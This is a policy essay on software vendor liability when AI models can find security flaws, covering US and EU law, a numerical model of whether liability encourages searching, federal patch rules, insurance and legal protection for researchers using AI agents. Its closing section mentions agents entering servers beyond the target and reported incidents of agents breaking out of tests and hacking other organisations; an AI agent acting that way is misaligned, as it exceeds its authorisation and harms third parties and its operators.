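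That argument depends partly on what other vendors do, since courts treat professional custom as evidence of reasonable care. Large companies are already fixing many flaws (Microsoft fixed a record 622 in one monthly release in July 2026), but a small storage vendor could argue that it should not be compared to Microsoft. But custom is not conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tug company responsible for cargo lost in a storm because its tugs lacked working radios that would have picked up the weather warnings, even though most tug companies did not supply radios at the time. The court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device, and a lawyer for the family could argue the same about AI scanning.

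A vendor would have a good defence to a negligence claim if only a restricted model could have found the error, because a company can't be careless for failing to use a model that its developer refused to supply. The Directive's development risk defence may protect the vendor less.

A safe harbor would give vendors more certainty, but its value for security would depend on how quickly it was updated. Dempsey drew possible elements from guidance by Microsoft and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that predates models such as Mythos. If the standard did not change, a vendor could keep its protection while using tools that attackers' AI had surpassed. If the standard required only "AI scanning", a single run of the cheapest model might satisfy it. Several proposals would let an agency such as NIST or the FTC revise the rules, which would help only if the agency could keep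 up with new models.

### The 2026 strategy and the bills before Congress

The White House's *President Trump’s Cyber Strategy for America* (2026), published on 6 March, promises to reduce compliance burdens and to "address liability". It doesn't make clear whether vendors would become more or less liable. The phrase appears in a passage against costly checklists, so it probably means protecting companies. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reads the strategy as a departure from the 2023 plan to shift liability towards software developers.

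An action plan was supposed to give the strategy's details, but the government does not appear to have released it with the strategy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy* (2026). The strategy calls for AI-enabled security tools on federal networks, so the administration favours using AI to defend the government's own systems even though it no longer requires vendors to attest that they develop software securely.

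The most relevant bill of late 2026, the *Telecommunications Cybersecurity and Resilience Act*, could reduce liability. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz, a Republican, introduced it on 24 September, after Chinese hackers had broken into nearly all the major US telecoms companies. The bill would create a group of officials and industry members, including equipment manufacturers and software providers, to write voluntary best practices for telecoms companies and their suppliers. Independent assessors could certify companies that follow these practices.

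In November, the privacy advocacy group EPIC argued in *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement* that the bill would limit both the liability of major technology firms and the power of states to act against them. EPIC called this dangerous at a time when AI is exposing so many flaws. If EPIC is right, the bill would protect companies without adding the new liability that the 2023 strategy had proposed in exchange for protection.

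Congress must also decide whether to renew a law that protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. A stopgap measure preserves that protection only until 11 December 2026, and banks, utilities and other industries want it extended through 2035, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. The law encourages companies to warn each other about attacks but does not make vendors liable for selling flawed products.

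The bills that would create new liability are aimed at AI. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and allow individuals and attorneys general to sue over them. It would also make many liability waivers unenforceable, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have introduced a separate bill on hacking by AI agents. It covers both the agents' developers and their operators, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). The AI LEAD Act contains much of what Sharma and Zipursky want for software in general, but it would help the family only if the faulty part of the storage device were an AI system.

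All of these are still bills, and any that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

### The case against liability

Software companies argue that liability would make products less secure by diverting money and attention. Henry Young of BSA, a software trade group, told The Record that companies worrying about liability may spend less time on "higher-value activities". The burden would be heaviest for small firms, which cannot spread the cost of lawyers, insurance and compliance staff over millions of sales. Sharma replies that regulation did not destroy the car industry. The comparison is fair for large vendors, but a two-person software company has little in common with a carmaker. Musser's limit on who can sue would help such a company more, because a single mistake would not expose it to claims from everyone the software affected. Cheap AI scanning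 also lowers the cost of taking precautions.

Critics also object that nobody knows what "reasonable" security means. In R Street Institute's *Software liability*, Brandon Pugh warns that people could exploit an ambiguous law for money and sue good and bad companies alike. Pugh had worked as a legislative lawyer in New Jersey on a bill that gave no private right to sue over data breaches and protected companies whose security programmes reasonably conformed to industry standards. Supporters of liability can point to the consistent minimum that the FTC has applied across dozens of cases. The objection is much weaker against a short list of forbidden practices, since a vendor can check whether it has left out a login page. But such a list would catch only the crudest mistakes, and attempts to grade software security more finely have repeatedly failed.

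The industry says the market already punishes insecure vendors, and that customers who want better terms can negotiate them. Delta's case gives the point about negotiation some support, because the judge considered both companies sophisticated and able to write a different contract. Most customers lack that bargaining power, and few know enough about security to ask for better terms.

Another objection is that a criminal, not the vendor, does the damage. American tort law is cautious about making one person pay for another's crime, but it sometimes does, for example when a landlord fails to protect tenants from a foreseeable attack. Musser thinks the comparison is a poor fit for most software proposals, because it would be odd to make a vendor pay when a hacker uses its mistake to erase files but not when the same kind of mistake erases them on its own.

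Open-source software is a separate problem because many of its developers are unpaid and have no contract with its users. Making them liable by law could lead them to stop sharing their code. The 2023 strategy would have avoided this by holding companies responsible for the open-source components they put in commercial products, much as the EU has done. As many as 93% of cloud servers used Log4j, an open-source component, when researchers found its flaw. Under the strategy's approach, the companies that sold products containing Log4j would have faced any claims.

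Musser himself criticizes most proposals for covering only vulnerabilities. In 2017 Russian state hackers slipped malicious code into accounting software made by Linkos Group, a Ukrainian company, and the resulting NotPetya attack did about $10 billion of damage. Linkos could hardly have stopped attackers that skilled, yet most proposals would expose a company in its position to liability. The same proposals would not cover CrowdStrike, whose rushed update caused losses of a similar size though no hacker was involved.

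A vendor liable only for vulnerabilities would also have a reason to rush out patches for low-risk flaws, even if the patches broke its customers' computers. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, the Federal Aviation Administration and others within days of each other. Hendrix and Faler see them as a sign that rushed patches are breaking systems, though the timing alone does not prove it. Musser's rule would require a vendor to take care with both the flaw and the patch.

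## Whether liability makes vendors search harder or look away

Liability gives a vendor a reason to find flaws in its software before an attacker does. But searching also produces a written list of flaws, and any that the vendor doesn't fix can become evidence against it. A vendor that expects to fix few of the flaws it finds may therefore be better off not searching.

### What a search does to expected liability

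Suppose a product contains *N* flaws. Each has a probability *p* of leading to an attack, an attack does damage *D* to all the affected customers together, and their claims succeed with probability *q*₀. A vendor that never searches can expect to pay

*L*₀ = *N* × *p* × *D* × *q*₀

Now suppose an AI model finds all the flaws and the vendor repairs a share *f* of them. The rest stay in its records, which raises the probability of a successful claim to *q*₁. The vendor can then expect to pay

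*L*₁ = *N* × (1 − *f*) × *p* × *D* × *q*₁

*N*, *p* and *D* appear in both expressions, so they cancel. The search lowers expected liability only if (1 − *f*) × *q*₁ is smaller than *q*₀, which means

*f* > 1 − *q*₀/*q*₁

This leaves aside the cost of searching and repairing. To see how it works, give the storage device 100 flaws, each with a 0.5% chance of causing €1 million of damage. The expected damage to customers is €500,000. Let claims succeed 30% of the time without a record and 60% of the time with one, so that the vendor has to repair more than half of the flaws to benefit. (All these numbers are illustrative.)

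| What the vendor does | Expected damage to customers | Chance that a claim succeeds | Expected liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not search | €500,000 | 30% | €150,000 |
| Searches and repairs 60 flaws | €200,000 | 60% | €120,000 |
| Searches and repairs 40 flaws | €300,000 | 60% | €180,000 |
| Searches and repairs 60 flaws that account for only 40% of the damage | €300,000 | 60% | €180,000 |

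In the third row, the search adds €30,000 to the vendor's liability but spares customers €200,000 of damage, so liability discourages a search that would have made people safer.

The last row matters because engineers rarely repair flaws at random. Sistany argues that teams do the cheap repairs first, and that a flaw is often both expensive to repair and attractive to attackers because much of the product depends on the faulty part. Sistany concedes that there are exceptions. A memory error in code that reads files from strangers, like the one in the device's preview code, is usually cheap to repair and valuable to attackers. Still, the *f* in the formula has to be the share of expected damage that the repairs remove, which a count of closed tickets may overstate.

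It may also understate it. Atkinson's *Security Stagflation* cites a June 2026 analysis by FIRST, an association of security response teams, which found that only about 7% of the year's published vulnerabilities were known to be exploited or had more than a 10% predicted chance of it. A vendor that can identify its few dangerous flaws could prevent most of the damage by repairing only those. It is much less clear whether a vendor can do this for unpublished flaws, which have no public score.

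Real searches also miss some flaws, which stay at *q*₀ whether or not the vendor searched. The threshold therefore applies to the share of *found* flaws that the vendor repairs. If the model finds 50 of the 100 and the vendor repairs 30, expected liability is €135,000. A stronger model makes searching more rewarding for a vendor that repairs most of what it finds, and more damaging for one that doesn't.

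Even in the favourable case, sixty repairs reduce expected liability by only €30,000, or €500 each, before the cost of the search. A day of an engineer's time can cost that much. On these numbers, a vendor would need another reason to do the work, such as the Cyber Resilience Act's repair duty or the fear of losing customers.

### Records as evidence, with and without fault

Suppose an engineer at the storage company had written that anyone on the internet could log in without a password, and that the fix was postponed to the next release. A judge could understand the defect from that note, so the owner would not need an expert to explain it. Sistany calls a rated, postponed and documented finding unusually good evidence, because it shows both that the product was defective and that the vendor could foresee the harm. In the EU, a court can order the vendor to disclose such a record.

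The effect of the record depends on the kind of liability. Under strict liability, the vendor owes compensation whether or not it knew about the flaw, so the record only makes the defect easier to prove. If the owner could prove the defect just as well without it, *q*₁ would equal *q*₀, the threshold would be zero and every repair would reduce what the vendor expects to pay. The revised Product Liability Directive narrows the gap between *q*₀ and *q*₁, because its presumptions help claimants without inside evidence. If they raised *q*₀ to 50% while *q*₁ stayed at 60%, the vendor would need to repair only 17% of the flaws it found.

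Negligence makes knowledge much more important. A vendor that never found the flaw can argue that a reasonable company would have missed it too, but a vendor that found it and shipped anyway cannot. If claims succeed 10% of the time without a record and 60% with one, the threshold is 83%. In the United States, a court may also award punitive damages against a company that knowingly exposed people to danger, so the record can raise the amount as well as the chance of winning. (Where a licence or the economic loss rule defeats the claim anyway, both probabilities are close to zero and liability gives no reason to search or to avoid searching.)

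Under negligence, a vendor benefits from ignorance only while courts consider ignorance reasonable. If judges come to regard an AI search as ordinary care, as the court in *The T.J. Hooper* did with radios on tugs, a vendor that never looked will lose more often, which raises *q*₀ and lowers the threshold. A legislature can also lower the threshold by reducing *q*₁, with a safe harbor for vendors that search and then repair the most dangerous flaws first.

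Vendors can also lower *q*₁ by giving good reasons for waiting. Atkinson, chief information security officer at the non-profit Center for Internet Security, recommends that every postponed repair have a named owner, a written account of what protects the product in the meantime, and an expiry date. The decision should reopen automatically if attackers start using the flaw. A court would probably judge such a file more leniently than a ticket marked "no time". Sistany worries about the effect on priorities, because paperwork is cheaper than repairs and is the only part of the job that outsiders can see.

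A vendor could also keep *q*₁ low by searching without writing anything down, but that would breach the Cyber Resilience Act's record-keeping duty once that duty applies. Not searching at all would breach the testing duty. A vendor could comply with both duties and still search less thoroughly than it could.

Some products already come with a signed record of known flaws. Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying secure products, lets an evaluator approve a product with unrepaired vulnerabilities if exploiting them would take more effort than the certificate covers. The evaluator's score depends partly on the time and expertise an attack requires. Sistany points out that capable AI models reduce both, yet nobody has to revisit the certificate when attacks become easier. A vendor could defend itself over a 2028 attack with a 2025 document that lists the flaw as too hard to exploit.

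### Whether repairing flaws reduces attacks

The model assumes that each repair removes some danger. *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (Rescorla, 2004) disputes this. It argues that a flaw does no harm if a well-meaning researcher finds it and tells nobody, because attackers still have to find it themselves or learn about it from a disclosure. The benefit of finding and repairing a flaw therefore depends on how likely attackers were to find the same one.

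Another participant in the discussion, Thor Lancelot Simon, objected that the flaws he found were very much the ones other people found. Rescorla answered that independent rediscovery was an open question that had not been studied enough.

AI strengthens Simon's side of the argument. When the vendor, the researcher and the criminal can all run similar AI models on the same code, their findings are likely to overlap, and staying quiet protects customers for less time. This raises *p* in the model. If *p* rises from 0.5% to 2%, the vendor that repairs 60 flaws saves €120,000 instead of €30,000, or €2,000 per repair. But *p* does not affect the threshold, so a higher *p* does not give a vendor that repairs too few flaws a reason to search. For the vendor that repairs only 40, the extra liability from searching also quadruples, to €120,000.

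Rescorla also doubts, in Sistany's summary, that removing one flaw from a product full of them hinders an attacker much. The formula treats each flaw as a separate risk with its own share of the damage. But if any one of 100 flaws is enough to let an attacker erase the family's photographs, repairing 60 may prevent far fewer than 60% of attacks. Repairs then protect customers only when the vendor has removed nearly all the flaws attackers can find, or has redesigned the product so that a single mistake no longer exposes everything.

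It is also safer to fix a flaw before launch, when no customer has the flawed version. A patch for a device already in people's homes can reveal the flaw to attackers.

### Duties that begin when a vendor knows

The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty begins only when someone exploits a flaw. Sistany argues that requiring vendors to report or repair a flaw within a fixed time of finding it themselves could backfire. This would be a "tax on looking", because a vendor that searched harder would acquire more obligations. The easiest way to comply would be to search less or record less, and an authority that saw a shorter list of flaws could not tell whether the software had improved.

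A compliance specialist took the opposite view of the current rule, telling Sistany that a sensible vendor will repair the flaws it finds to avoid an attack that starts the 24-hour reporting deadline. Sistany accepts that vendors have this incentive but says it changes the order of repairs more than their number, which depends on how many engineers are available before the release date. The incentive also favours repairing shallow flaws that outsiders are likely to find. Sistany concedes that AI could correct this bias by making deep flaws easy to find too. The vendor would then have good reason to repair everything at once, but would have no more engineers to do it.

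One American rule does attach deadlines to an organisation's own findings. On 10 June 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, or BOD 26-04, which tells federal civilian agencies how quickly to repair vulnerabilities in the systems they use. CISA (2026) gave the shrinking time between a patch and an attack, which AI may shorten further, as a reason for the change. Agencies consider whether the system is reachable from outside, whether attackers are known to use the flaw, whether they could automate the whole attack, and whether it would give them total or partial control. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), a guide by a company that sells vulnerability management tools, explains the deadlines:

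| Time to repair | Example |
|---|---|
| 3 days, plus a check for signs of a break-in | Attackers already use the flaw and it gives them total control |
| 3 days | No known attacks yet, but the system is exposed and an automated attack could take total control |
| 14 days | Most other flaws that attackers already use |
| 60 days | An internal system that an automated attack could partly control |
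| Next major upgrade | None of the four risk factors applies |

At one large agency, CISA found that only 1% of the vulnerabilities fell into the three-day class and more than 60% could wait for an upgrade. An agency can extend a deadline by taking the system off the internet, but the deadline shortens if CISA learns of attacks.

According to Sistany, an agency's deadline starts running when CISA lists the flaw as exploited or when the agency identifies it on one of its own systems and updates a central dashboard, whichever comes first. Sistany treats this rule as an exception to the claim that such duties discourage looking, and one that shows what makes them workable. CISA added the deadlines after it had a way to see whether agencies were scanning. It had already required them to send vulnerability data to the dashboard automatically, or to file reports by hand every two weeks if they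 could not, so an agency that stopped scanning would leave a visible gap.

The comparison with vendors is limited. An agency's scanner checks the agency's computers for flaws that are already published, and CISA supplies the answers to three of the four questions for each one. A vendor that runs an AI model on its own source code is looking for flaws that nobody has described. An authority has no outside list to check the vendor's results against, so it can't tell a lazy search that finds ten flaws from a thorough search of code that contains only ten.

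BOD 26-04 does not bind contractors directly, but it can still reach vendors through government purchasing. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* notes that agencies must review their contracts for needed changes. The quickest effect has come from FedRAMP, the programme that certifies cloud services for federal use. After the directive, FedRAMP (2026) moved the date when its new vulnerability rules would become mandatory from June 2027 to 7 December 2026. It also said it would revoke the certification of any service still not following them after 7 March 2027.

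Sistany writes that nothing equivalent to the dashboard exists between a vendor and any authority. That will soon be less true for cloud providers. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) requires them to search persistently for vulnerabilities by appropriate means, which may include penetration tests and bug bounties, and to treat a failure in the search process as a vulnerability. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) requires them to report at least once a month. If a provider has not repaired or fully neutralised a flaw within 192 days of evaluating it, or does not intend to, it must list the flaw as "accepted" and explain why.

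These rules counter the disincentive to look for flaws by adding a separate duty to search for them. They are weaker than the dashboard because providers evaluate and report their own findings, and most of the repair deadlines are only recommendations. They also cover cloud services but not storage devices in people's homes. Still, they offer a way to test Sistany's prediction that a duty triggered by knowledge will reduce the number of flaws companies find unless an independent record exists. Sistany accepts that steady numbers would prove the argument wrong. If cloud providers report as many flaws in late 2027 as they do in the first months, a search duty backed by the threat of losing government customers may be enough to keep them looking.

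Other buyers could ask vendors for what Sistany calls release coverage, the share of confirmed flaws that the vendor repaired before shipping a version. This is close to the *f* in the model. But a vendor could raise its coverage by searching less. A vendor that finds 100 flaws and repairs 60 has 60% coverage. If it stops scanning an old module that contains 30 of the unrepaired flaws, its coverage rises to 86% with no change to the product. Sistany therefore wants vendors to publish the scope of the search along with the percentage.

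### What the repair statistics measure

The figures closest to *f* are from Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which found that organisations fully repaired only 26% of the flaws that CISA lists as exploited, and took a median of 43 days. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* adds that the data cover more than 13,000 organisations, and that the median organisation had 16 such flaws to fix, up from 11.

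Verizon's 26% describes customers installing patches that mostly already existed, while *f* describes vendors repairing their own code, so the figure doesn't belong in the formula. Using it would raise expected liability from €150,000 to €222,000 and make searching look like a serious mistake. A storage company might repair every flaw it finds and still have customers who never install the updates, or it could have a long list of flaws it has told nobody about even though its customers install every available patch.

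The numbers also depend heavily on what is counted. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes the more than one billion repair records that the security company Qualys contributed to Verizon's research, which count a flaw separately each time it turns up on a customer's system. By that measure, 35% of cases were still open four weeks after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% the year before, and about 9% seemed likely to stay open indefinitely. Organisations took a median of nine days to close the cases they did close. These figures probably differ from the 26% and 43 days because of how cases are counted. An organisation that patches 990 of its 1,000 computers has closed 99% of its cases but has not fully repaired the flaw.

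Organisations patched 63.7 million cases before CISA listed the flaws as exploited, 30% more than in the previous year. The share they patched early still fell from 16.6% to 12.1%, because the total grew faster, not because they put in less effort. Abbasi concludes that organisations need automated repairs, and Qualys sells tools for this, but that commercial interest does not easily explain the growth in the workload. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) notes that the data come from 2025, before the latest frontier models, so they cannot show what happened to repairs after Mythos Preview and its successors appeared.

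Evidence about repairs at the source is more scattered. According to Atkinson, the automated systems in the AI Cyber Challenge final produced patches for 11 of the 18 real flaws they found. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that fewer than 1% of the vulnerabilities found through Project Glasswing, the programme that let selected organisations use Mythos Preview, had patches. That count came only weeks after the programme began, and a flaw may need checking, reporting and testing before a patch appears. Mozilla's 423 security fixes in a single month show that a well-staffed vendor can move much faster.

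AI may raise *f* by writing the repairs too. Sistany cites research systems that produce plausible patches for more than 80% of the flaws in test collections. If the storage vendor achieved 80% in practice, its expected liability would fall to €60,000. But the research counted a patch as plausible if it stopped a known attack and passed the existing tests, and the researchers had already located the flaws. The vendor still has to test, adapt and release the patch. Sistany thinks those steps cost more than writing it, but acknowledges having no published cost breakdown to prove it.

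### How vendors, lawyers and insurers respond

A vendor that does not know about a law will not weigh *q*₀ against *q*₁ or change its spending because of it. Greenbone's *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026) quotes a survey by two open-source organisations, OpenSSF and Linux Foundation Research, in which 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with the Cyber Resilience Act. That share had risen since the previous year, even though the first deadline was months away. Greenbone sells scanning products and has an interest in alarming its readers, and the survey may not represent companies that make devices.

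Some companies that follow the law are likely to manage the evidence of flaws as well as the flaws themselves. A lawyer who co-wrote the Inside Privacy note advertises experience in supervising security assessments "under privilege", which in the United States can keep communications with lawyers from being disclosed to an opponent in court. This can let a vendor search for flaws while keeping *q*₁ low. It works less well in the many EU countries that do not protect correspondence with in-house lawyers, and privilege generally covers legal advice, not underlying facts such as a login page's missing password check.

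The Directive is too new to have produced results to study. A useful test would compare vendors of consumer devices, which the Directive exposes to claims, with vendors of office software, which it mostly does not. If liability matters, the device makers should increase their spending on both searches and repairs more than the office software vendors do. Rising sales of AI scanners alone would not show that liability matters, since vendors also buy scanners because they fear attackers, because large customers insist on it, or because the tools have become cheap.

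Insurance could strengthen the incentive or remove it. If an insurer pays the claims and charges every storage company the same premium, a vendor that repairs 60 flaws gains nothing from its lower expected liability. If the premium depends on how many flaws the vendor repairs, the vendor benefits without waiting for a lawsuit. To set that premium, the insurer must know the vendor's coverage, and Sistany notes that nobody currently reports it. An insurer that asks for a list of known flaws before issuing a policy may give vendors another reason to keep the list short.

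Insurers also have trouble setting the overall price. Atkinson argues that their models rely on losses from a time when flaws were found at a fairly steady rate, whereas someone with an AI model can now decide how many to find. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, described prices for cyber insurance in 2026 as only marginally adequate and likely to weaken. It was also updating its disaster scenarios but, according to Atkinson, expressly excluded AI from the update. One flaw in a shared library could lead to claims against dozens of insured vendors in the same week, the kind of loss insurers find hardest to spread.

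### Who can pay for the repairs

Large vendors have the most to gain from repairs because liability grows with the number of customers, while the cost of writing and testing a patch mostly does not. Suppose a small competitor sells a similar device to a tenth as many people. Each attack does a tenth of the damage, so repairing 60 flaws saves the competitor €3,000, or €50 per repair, for nearly the same work. A vendor with a hundred times as many customers as the original company would save €50,000 per repair.

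A small company may also be unable to pay a large judgment. If its assets are worth €100,000, it loses no more than that in a €1 million case, and the owners may prefer to risk bankruptcy. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. Higher liability does little to change its behaviour, though it could still make an importer or insurer refuse to deal with the company.

Cheap searches do not solve this, because the expense now comes after the search. Small vendors also get less free help than they used to. The US government's National Vulnerability Database adds severity ratings and other details to published flaws, which saves each company from assessing them alone. Its analysts processed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, about 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. Atkinson reports that since April 2026 the database has prioritized flaws that attackers already use, along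 with flaws in software that the federal government uses and in other critical software. It lists the rest without scheduling the extra analysis, and these may well include flaws in the components of a cheap storage device.

Volunteers who maintain open-source libraries generally owe no compensation, so *q*₀ and *q*₁ are both zero and liability gives them no reason to search or to avoid searching. Checking vulnerability reports still takes their time. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying for reports in early 2026 because checking the low-quality and AI-assisted ones had become too much work. They still accept reports without payment. HackerOne, the company that handled the payments, also paused new submissions to its open-source programme, the Internet Bug Bounty.

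The two programmes had somewhat different problems. Bad reports overwhelmed curl, and ending the reward removes a reason to send them. Atkinson attributes HackerOne's pause to a widening gap between the number of flaws people found and the number maintainers could repair. Better filtering does not help with that, since a volunteer who receives thirty accurate reports in a month still has thirty repairs to make.

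Vendor liability may add to the reports that open-source maintainers have to handle, because vendors that search their own products will also find flaws in the open-source libraries they use. A vendor could pay the maintainers to make the repairs, and its own liability for the library gives it some reason to. But suppose fifty vendors use the same library and a repair would save each of them €500. The total saving of €25,000 would easily pay for a careful fix, but each vendor would save the same €500 if another vendor paid, so each has a reason to wait.

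## Legal protection for independent researchers who use AI

The Product Liability Directive lets a family whose storage device was wiped by a flaw claim compensation from the vendor, and the Cyber Resilience Act lets authorities fine the vendor, but neither gives independent researchers permission to look for flaws or test the vendor's computers. Whether researchers may do so depends on computer-crime law, copyright law and contracts.

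Suppose a security researcher in Brussels buys one of the storage devices in 2028 and, without a request from the vendor, uses an AI agent to look for flaws in it. The agent can attack the device on the researcher's desk, or it can follow the device's internet connection to the servers that let owners reach their photographs from a phone.

### Testing one's own copy and probing a live service

Hacking laws forbid access that a computer's owner has not allowed, so people who break into their own devices generally commit no crime. Copyright law is a more likely obstacle. Vendors often protect a device's software with encryption or other digital locks, and section 1201 of the US Copyright Act forbids bypassing them, even on products people own. The Librarian of Congress grants exemptions every three years. One of them, renewed in October 2024, covers good-faith security research on a device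 that the researcher acquired lawfully or has the owner's permission to test. The researcher must design the work to avoid harm and use the results mainly to improve security. The exemption covers bypassing a lock but not selling tools for doing so, and it does not excuse breaking other laws.

The EU has no copyright exemption specifically for security research. Its 2009 Software Directive lets a lawful user observe, study and test a program while running it. Turning a compiled program back into readable code involves copying it, which the directive expressly allows only to make other software work with the program. In *Top System v Belgian State* (2021), the Court of Justice held that a lawful buyer may also do this to correct errors, within limits that a contract can set. A researcher who wants to find and report an error is in a similar position, but the ruling does not clearly cover them.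 Using a cloud AI model adds to the doubt because it puts another copy of the readable code on someone else's computer.

Hacking law applies in full to the vendor's servers, because the vendor owns them and they hold strangers' photographs. In Germany, a programmer investigating a fault for a customer of the software company Modern Solution found a password stored in plain text in the company's program. The password opened a database on the company's server with records of about 700,000 shoppers. In January 2024 a court in Jülich fined the programmer €3,000 for accessing that data. An AI agent that finds a password in the storage device's software could try it on the vendor's server within seconds, unless something stops it.

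The Product Liability Directive makes vendors liable for flaws in a device and in the servers it needs, but independent researchers can test only the device without the vendor's permission. Customers therefore depend on the vendor and the people it invites to find flaws in the servers.

### What EU law says about researchers

The European Union's *Directive 2013/40/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013) sets common definitions of computer crimes. Article 3, *Illegal access to information systems*, requires member states to punish people who intentionally gain access to a system "without right" by infringing a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor. According to the Cyber Policy Portal, a database run by a UN research institute, access is not "without right" if the owner authorises it or national law permits it. The directive therefore lets member states protect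 researchers by passing a law that permits their work.

The directive doesn't oblige them to do so. Under Recital 12, governments should try to provide legal ways to detect and report security gaps. Under Recital 17, testing on a company's instructions should not lead to criminal liability, nor should access that is unauthorised only because it breaks terms of service. Neither recital helps the researcher in Brussels much, because deliberately bypassing a login page is intentional access even if the researcher means to help.

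NIS2, the EU's 2022 directive on the cybersecurity of important organisations, makes it easier for researchers to report vulnerabilities. Under Article 12, each member state must name a CSIRT, an incident response team, to coordinate disclosure. Researchers can ask this team to contact the vendor and help negotiate a timetable, and they can report anonymously. Recital 60 encourages governments to adopt guidelines against prosecuting researchers and to exempt them from civil liability, but does not require either, so protection still varies between countries.

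Under Article 15 of the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, anyone may voluntarily report a flaw to one of the same coordinators or to ENISA. A voluntary report creates no new obligations for the person who makes it, but the article still expressly allows criminal investigation and prosecution. The Act also requires vendors to have a disclosure policy, but the policy need not include a promise not to sue.

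### The Belgian and Portuguese exemptions

Belgium introduced a legal exemption for researchers in 2023 and now includes it in its 2024 law implementing NIS2. Portugal added one to its cybercrime law through a December 2025 decree. Both exemptions can protect a researcher who never asked the system's owner for permission but meets every condition.

| | Belgium | Portugal |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | No intent to defraud or cause harm | Only to find flaws that the researcher did not create and to improve security by disclosing them; no financial benefit beyond normal professional pay |
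| Limits on testing | Nothing beyond what is necessary and proportionate to verify the flaw and report it | Only what is necessary to find the flaw, with no disruption, damage, or altered or deleted data; no denial-of-service attacks, phishing or other social engineering, password theft or malware |
| Personal and other data | Covered by the general test of necessity and proportionality | No unlawful processing of personal data; the researcher must keep any data confidential and delete it within ten days of the repair |
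| Reporting | A short notice to the organisation and the national CSIRT within 24 hours of discovery, and a full report within 72 hours | Immediately, to the system's owner, the national cybersecurity centre and anyone responsible for affected personal data |
| Further conditions | No publication without the national CSIRT's consent; a written agreement in advance for certain bodies, such as the intelligence services and courts | If the owner consented to the test, the researcher must still report any flaws to the national centre |

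The Belgian conditions are easier to check than Portugal's, because an authority can look at the time on a notice but may have to argue about what "immediately" means. Portugal's list of forbidden techniques makes it clearer to researchers what not to do, but its rule on money could cause trouble. A salaried tester is paid normally, but a freelance researcher who hopes for a reward from the vendor may not know whether it counts as normal pay.

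National exemptions also have limited reach. The storage vendor is based outside the EU. If its servers are too, Belgian law can protect the researcher from prosecution in Belgium but not in the country where the servers are. An AI agent moving between servers can cross several borders in one session without the researcher noticing.

Other countries rely on prosecutors' discretion. By policy, Dutch prosecutors consider whether a researcher acted in the public interest, did no more than necessary and chose the least intrusive method. Germany's justice ministry proposed a statutory exemption in November 2024, after the Modern Solution fine.

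### The United States and the United Kingdom

The main US hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA), which covers people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant had looked up a licence plate in a police database in exchange for money. The Supreme Court held that this did not violate the Act. It treated access as either allowed or not, regardless of purpose, and the sergeant was entitled to use the database.

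After Van Buren v. United States, a researcher does not commit a federal crime merely by using information for a purpose that a website's terms forbid. The Supreme Court left open whether a contract can make access unauthorized or only a technical barrier can. Getting past a login page without permission remains legally risky either way.

In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors to decline cases against good-faith security researchers. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and who use what they learn mainly to make that kind of product or its users safer. Finding a flaw to extort money from the vendor does not qualify. The policy governs only which cases the department brings, and the department can change it. It does not bind state prosecutors, and it does not stop a company that has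 lost at least $5,000, which can include the cost of investigating a break-in, from suing under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

None of the ten state bills on advanced AI examined in Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) contains a safe harbor for good-faith researchers.

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access a crime and has no defence for research. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was working on a statutory defence for experts who find and report vulnerabilities within certain safeguards. Until Parliament enacts one, a researcher in London who probes a live service without permission must rely on prosecutors deciding that a case would not be in the public interest.

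### Authorisation when the agent chooses the steps

All these rules assume that a person decides what to access. *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that hacking law in general assumes a human intended the break-in. But the researcher in Brussels may choose only the target and leave the agent to choose everything else unsupervised.

A US appeals court has begun to address this problem in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, whose AI agent shopped on Amazon's site for users after Amazon had told the company to keep it away. According to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), the court held that under the CFAA a person, not the agent, does the accessing, and it rejected a lower court's injunction. When one company builds an agent and someone else uses it, it can be hard to say who that person is. In the storage example, the researcher is the obvious candidate because they selected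 the target and started the test.

The person must also have acted intentionally. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Justice Department guidance that prosecutors must be ready to prove the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. That knowledge would be difficult to prove if the researcher told the agent to test only the box and it entered the vendor's server anyway. Leonard Bailey, a former Justice Department official who helped write its policy on researchers, told Johnson he would not consider a CFAA charge over the AI companies' recent incidents, in which agents broke out of tests and hacked other organisations.

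This defence may not work twice. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer Johnson interviewed, argues that only the first company whose agent left its scope could plausibly say it did not know this could happen. The argument is contested, since knowing about a risk is not the same as intending the result, but it could still count against a researcher whose agent had left its scope and who ran it again with the same settings.

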